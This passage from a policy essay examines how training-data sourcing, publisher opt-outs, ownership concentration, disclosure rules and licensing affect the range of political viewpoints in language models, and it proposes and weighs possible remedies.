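Two versions of Olmo 3 lost about two thirds of their diversity in post-training, so this stage probably has the most room for improvement. Developers already choose the example answers and rewards, so making them more balanced adds little expense.

Anthropic described one approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company rewarded its models for answers that didn't reveal a political side, then tested them on 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an argument supporting a Democratic policy, and the other for an argument supporting a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, though it was also the main judge.

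A model can do well on a test like this and still give a narrow range of viewpoints. If it gives two arguments for a housing estate and two against, it treats both sides equally, even if residents have made ten arguments. Developers could instead reward an answer for the share of residents' arguments it includes and penalize invented ones. They would need a list of the real arguments on each question, which takes time and money to collect.

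The main objection to training models to give both sides is that someone has to decide which questions deserve balance. Equal space is reasonable in a housing dispute but misleading on whether the climate is warming. This training also can't supply arguments that a model never learned. If the corpus includes only the objectors' text from a housing dispute, the model will give only generic reasons for building the homes.

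### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The US government has tried to settle the question through its purchasing. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on the contracts in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that companies sell to the public, but it could still affect them, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

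The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government was using its purchasing power to push AI companies towards its own views. The order's wording supports this criticism, because its example of an ideological "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it includes no example from the right.

The requirements of truth and neutrality can also conflict. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models for truth and found that they usually favoured left-leaning statements. A company that trained for truth could therefore fail a neutrality test, and correcting the lean might make its model less accurate.

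The order lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Disclosure is probably the more useful part, since agencies can check a document more easily than they can define neutrality. But the order concerns a model's answers, and a model can sound neutral after learning from very few sources. The Media Research Center tried to extend the order to sources in its complaint to the budget office.

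### Recording outlets and capping owners

A developer can't manage the mix of owners in a corpus without knowing who they are. Most web corpora already keep each page's address, and researchers have published owner labels for thousands of news domains, so adding an outlet and an owner to each document should take little work. The labels would need dates, because newspapers change owners, and they still wouldn't identify the original owner of text that other sites have copied.

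Labels might also help the model directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining. Their model matched an ordinary one on general tests with a third less data. A model trained this way could perhaps learn that a claim comes from one outlet, rather than treating it as common knowledge, but Gao and colleagues didn't test political views.

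With owner labels, a developer could limit how much of the news comes from any one owner. In the earlier example of 100 equal outlets, one company owned 40 and another owned 20. If the developer caps each owner at 10% of the news it keeps, it has to discard 35 of the first company's 40 units of text and 15 of the second's 20. This raises the effective number of owners from 4.9 to 27.8, but the developer loses half the news.

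A cap on the amount of text from each owner would do more harm than good if it discarded the only reports from many county councils. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found little shared slant among papers in the same chain, so a cap could reduce variety to address slant that the chain didn't cause. Limiting only the text repeated across a chain's papers would be more precise, and ordinary deduplication already removes much of it. A strict cap makes more sense for an owner that distributes the same political line to all its outlets.

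### Correcting for opt-outs

Accurate and politically moderate outlets refuse AI crawlers most often, so the remaining news contains too little of their text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest, in one sentence and without testing the idea, that developers could measure which outlets block crawlers and adjust their sampling to compensate. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer a survey, by giving more weight to the answers of those who did.

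Suppose a corpus has 100 news outlets with equal amounts of text: 60 in the political centre, 20 on the left and 20 on the right. Then 60% of the centrist outlets opt out, along with 20% of those on the left and 5% of those on the right, which are roughly the blocking rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. That leaves 24 outlets in the centre, 16 on the left and 19 on the right, so the centre's share of the news falls from 60% to 41%.

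To restore the old proportions at the old size, the developer uses each group's text

original amount / remaining amount

times. For the centre, that is 60 / 24, or 2.5 times. The left's text needs 20 / 16, or 1.25, and the right's needs 20 / 19, or 1.05.

The table compares the old mix with two other possible targets. One assumes that a country's voters are 30% centrist, 30% left-wing and 40% right-wing. Each mix again has 100 units of text.

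| Target | Uses of each centrist text | Uses of each left-wing text | Uses of each right-wing text | Effective number of outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| Mix before the opt-outs | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 51 |
| A third for each group | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.75 | 57 |
| Mix of the country's voters | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.11 | 56 |

The first target gives the most extra weight to the centre, the second to the left and the third to the right, so a developer has to make a political choice among them. The old mix isn't inherently fairer than any other, because it only reflects which outlets published the most.

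All three corrections also lower the effective number of outlets, because they give some of the 59 remaining outlets more weight than others. The most repetitive one restores the centre's share by repeating articles 2.5 times from the 24 outlets that remain of the original 60. If the 36 that left were large papers with reporters in the state capital and the 24 that stayed are small ones, the corpus still has nothing from the state capital. If a county's only paper has opted out, the corpus has no articles from that paper to repeat.

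The size of the correction also depends on who rates the outlets. With Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's blocking rates for sites grouped by their audiences' politics, restoring the old mix would require using text from sites in the centre about 1.2 times instead of 2.5 times.

Repetition itself isn't a serious obstacle at these levels. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeating training text up to about four times worked almost as well as using new text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 34 European languages, repeating text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion. They also gave all languages equal weight at the start and end of training. The model beat three others of similar size on grammar and reading comprehension, but not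 on tests of general knowledge.

That is encouraging evidence that rebalancing can help a neglected group, although the models also differed in other ways. Languages are an easier case than politics, because it is easy to tell that a sentence is in Latvian, and few people object to a model that writes Latvian correctly.

Repeated text also carries a legal risk. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models are more likely to memorise passages they see often, and a chatbot that reproduces an article word for word could give its publisher grounds to sue.

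Wettig and colleagues showed that the choice of target test strongly affects which training data is selected, even when politics isn't involved. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on different mixtures of formats, then predicted which mixture would give the best score on a given test. For MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the method greatly increased the share of science and technology. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials. A mixture chosen for both tests raised a larger model's average score across nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%.

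Researchers could use the same method to find a mixture of training data that produces a wider range of political answers, if they could agree on how to score range. Until then, developers will probably keep adjusting their corpora to suit knowledge tests, which give them little reason to value council reports.

### Filtering out state propaganda

Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, also removed Russian propaganda from their corpus. They started with lists of banned websites, including those from Latvia's media regulator, but still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort that text into 200 topics and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

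Deleting text by topic catches propaganda on unlisted websites, which is useful because state wording can spread far beyond official sites. But it doesn't distinguish between viewpoints on a topic. An exiled Russian journalist who criticises the invasion of Ukraine uses many of the same keywords as a state broadcaster who defends it, so the filter probably removed both, leaving the model with less Russian text about the war from either side.

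The benchmarks in the TildeOpen paper cover language and knowledge, so they don't show whether the filter changed the model's answers about Ukraine. It would be more careful to remove the repeated official phrases, or to keep the propaganda and label its source, but either would take more work than deleting whole topics.

The reliability of a government blacklist depends on the government that issues it. A developer in Latvia may have good reason to trust the national regulator, but using a similar list from a government that has taken control of its regulator could remove the independent press from the training data.

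### Making companies name their sources

Most of these remedies would be easier to judge if outsiders knew what was in the training data. EU law has required summaries of that data for new models since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

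Companies have to follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of its stated aims is to help businesses that build on a model assess the diversity of its training data, but the template falls well short of what an auditor of news sources would need.

| What an auditor would need | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| The sites a company crawled | The top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
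| The amount of text from each site | Nothing. Companies give one total for all text, in one of three ranges |
| The sites in ready-made datasets such as Common Crawl | The name of each large dataset and a link to it |
| The publishers that licensed their text | Whether the company has any licences, and for what type of media |
| The pages a chatbot retrieves for its answers | Nothing, unless the model also learns from them |

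The gap for ready-made datasets is the most serious. About three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, and a company that used the same mix wouldn't have to name any of the sites behind that text. The size ranges are also very broad. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion would fall into the same range as a corpus a thousandth of the size. A company that licensed one small newspaper's archive would also give the same answer about licences as one that licensed all of News Corp's.

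The Commission defends these limits as a balance between openness and protecting trade secrets. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission reduced the detail and replaced exact figures with broad ranges.

Companies haven't always provided even this much. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One was a Microsoft document without the official title. Where the template asks whether the company used public datasets, Microsoft replied that it follows the laws on personal information.

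Enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August, and the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one.

Quality has improved less. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most companies said they used Common Crawl without saying which releases. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F:

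| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a high one doesn't mean that the corpus is diverse.

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's disclosure law requires only a "high-level summary". The first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were correspondingly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

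Disclosure may also achieve little even when companies comply. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare disclosure with nutrition labels on food and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A list of a million domains won't help someone who asks a chatbot about a housing estate. A researcher could use the list to group domains by owner, but this would be useful only if it gave the amount of text from each domain.

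The paperwork should take little effort, because a developer that crawls the web already has the addresses. The legal risk is greater, because a company that names the newspapers it crawled gives their lawyers evidence. This may explain why the summaries are so vague. The Commission can revise the template, and a modest first step would be to require developers to name the Common Crawl releases they used and the publishers they licensed from.

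### Counting AI in media mergers

Merger rules act before anyone publishes or crawls an article. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how large media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. The assessment has to consider the online environment. Dragomir (2026) argues in *Who Owns the Answer* that this should include AI systems.

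Dragomir wants regulators to look at which AI products people use for news, which outlets those products cite and which publishers have licences. If an AI company bought a newspaper group, for instance, the regulator would ask whether the company's chatbot might start to favour those papers. He also suggests a public register of the main AI products and their known deals with publishers.

The practical part of the proposal is a regular audit. Regulators would ask each product the same questions about elections, courts and local government in all the main national languages, then record whether the answers cite local papers, public broadcasters or only government sites. The audit needs no access to a company's data, so a small regulator could afford it. Dragomir has drawn up plans for seven countries but hasn't collected the data.

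Article 22 is a limited tool for widening the range of viewpoints in training data. A newspaper that licenses its archive to OpenAI hasn't merged with it, so the contract alone wouldn't normally trigger a review. The law also relies on each country to write and apply its own rules. US limits on broadcast ownership are based on station numbers and audience size, with no provision for AI.

Blocking a merger can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The best-supported harm from consolidation is the loss of local reporting, and a struggling paper without a buyer may close. Article 22 accounts for this risk by requiring regulators to consider whether the companies could survive without the deal.

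Dragomir himself raises the most worrying objection, that a government could use a pluralism audit to pressure independent outlets or to promote "trusted sources" that share its politics. As safeguards, he recommends an independent auditor with public methods and no official list of approved media. These safeguards are weakest where the government already controls much of the press, which is also where media concentration most affects what models learn.

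### Open collections

Developers can avoid disputes over consent by training on text that anyone may use. The largest English collections of this kind include the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text that Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Bergmanis and colleagues also used the Common Pile in training TildeOpen.

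Open text covers general knowledge much better than current affairs. Government documents, old books and research papers make up a large part of such collections, while few newspapers let anyone reuse their articles. A corpus built only from open text would have plenty of council minutes but very few interviews with the people who spoke at council meetings, so it might lean towards the official version of events.

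Public money could fill part of the gap if a national library paid publishers for newspapers and nonfiction books and offered the text to every developer on the same terms. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), by Javier de la Rosa and colleagues, reports on a project led by Norway's National Library that trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted text. Newspapers and nonfiction books improved the results, while fiction may have made them worse. The tests again measured skills rather than viewpoints.

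Public broadcasters could also release their archives. The editorially independent ones have almost disappeared from English FineWeb, so even a small release would make a visible difference. The objection is that taxpayers and licence-fee payers would be subsidising AI companies, whose products may draw audiences away from the broadcasters.

### Licences for everyone, or for no one exclusively

AI companies mostly sign individual contracts with large publishers. A collective licence, which one organisation negotiates for many publishers, could bring in small papers that no AI company would negotiate with separately. Publishers in the EU can already form such organisations, and a 2019 copyright directive lets member countries extend a collective licence to publishers that haven't joined, as long as those publishers can opt out. In the US, publishers that negotiate together risk breaking competition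 law. A 2021 bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have protected them when they bargained with large online platforms, but it never passed.

A statutory licence goes further, because the law itself grants permission and sets out how payment works. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025. It would let AI companies train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Publishers couldn't refuse, but they would be paid from royalties that the companies paid to a central body.

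How the body divides the money would matter as much as the total. Suppose it has $100 million for the 100 equal papers in the earlier example and pays by amount of text. The chain with 40 papers gets $40 million, and each independent gets $1 million. The chain can then cut its reporters, fill its pages with cheap articles and receive the same payment. Paying for original local reporting would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which articles qualify.

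Dragomir discusses a levy on AI companies as another option. Its supporters say that nobody can put a fair price on each article's contribution to a model, so companies should pay into a general fund for journalism. He thinks the problem is real but warns about bureaucracy and political control of the money. A newspaper that depends on a government fund may hesitate to criticise the government.

Limits on exclusive contracts would stop one AI company from buying reporting that its rivals then couldn't get. There seems to be no law specifically against exclusive news licences for AI, though ordinary competition law can apply if a powerful company uses them to shut out rivals. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a related investigation into whether Google was giving its own AI privileged access to publishers' content.

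A ban on exclusive licences would probably change little for now, because few of the known contracts seem to be exclusive. It could also cost publishers money, since a buyer may pay more for text that its competitors don't have. If rivals can't afford a licence anyway, a ban won't widen the range of text in their models.

### When diversity conflicts with consent

Moderate and accurate outlets are the most likely to opt out, so the simplest way to make a corpus more balanced would be to take their text anyway. Some developers may be legally free to do this. The US government has argued that training is fair use, and robots.txt is not legally binding by itself. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive gives publishers a right to refuse commercial text mining, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those refusals.

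There is a serious case for overriding refusals. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about public affairs, and they have no say in which newspapers opt out. If careful outlets leave and partisan ones stay, a private decision harms the public too. A refusal can also cover far more than the publisher considered, as when a chain applies one rule to every paper it owns.

But overriding refusals would hurt the outlets that a diverse corpus needs most. A publisher that can't refuse has no permission to sell, so it loses any licence income, and it may also lose readers. Dragomir cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

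Suppose a paper loses 10% of its income each year because of AI answers and cuts its reporting by the same proportion. After seven years, it publishes less than half as much as it did before. A developer that ignored the paper's opt-out would have gained its current articles but lost many of its future ones.

That example depends on publishers losing readers, and the Pew figures concern AI answers in search, not training. Many publishers might accept training if they could keep their work out of the AI answers that replace visits to their sites. Separate controls for the two uses would help, but the new opt-out covers both, so publishers that want links in Gemini's answers will have to let Google train on their text.

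A developer that honoured every website's terms of service could also lose nearly half its corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research by Longpre and colleagues which found that terms of service restricted 45% of the C4 dataset, while robots.txt files restricted about 5%. Nobody knows how losing that much text would affect the balance of views.

Some remedies would reduce the conflict without overriding anyone. Developers can use less text from partisan sites instead of taking more from moderate ones, although this makes the corpus smaller. Publishers could release older articles, which earn them little, and keep selling recent ones. EU law lets universities mine text for scientific research despite an opt-out, if they have lawful access to it. Researchers could use that exception to measure which views the opt-outs have removed, even if they couldn't pass the text on to AI companies.

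None of these options gives a model the withheld reports on this year's council votes. A developer needs the publisher's agreement to use those, and a small paper will rarely get an offer unless a collective licence or a public fund makes a deal worthwhile. Some publishers will still refuse at any price. A developer can respect that and tell users which kinds of local news its model lacks. This costs almost nothing and would at least warn users to look elsewhere.
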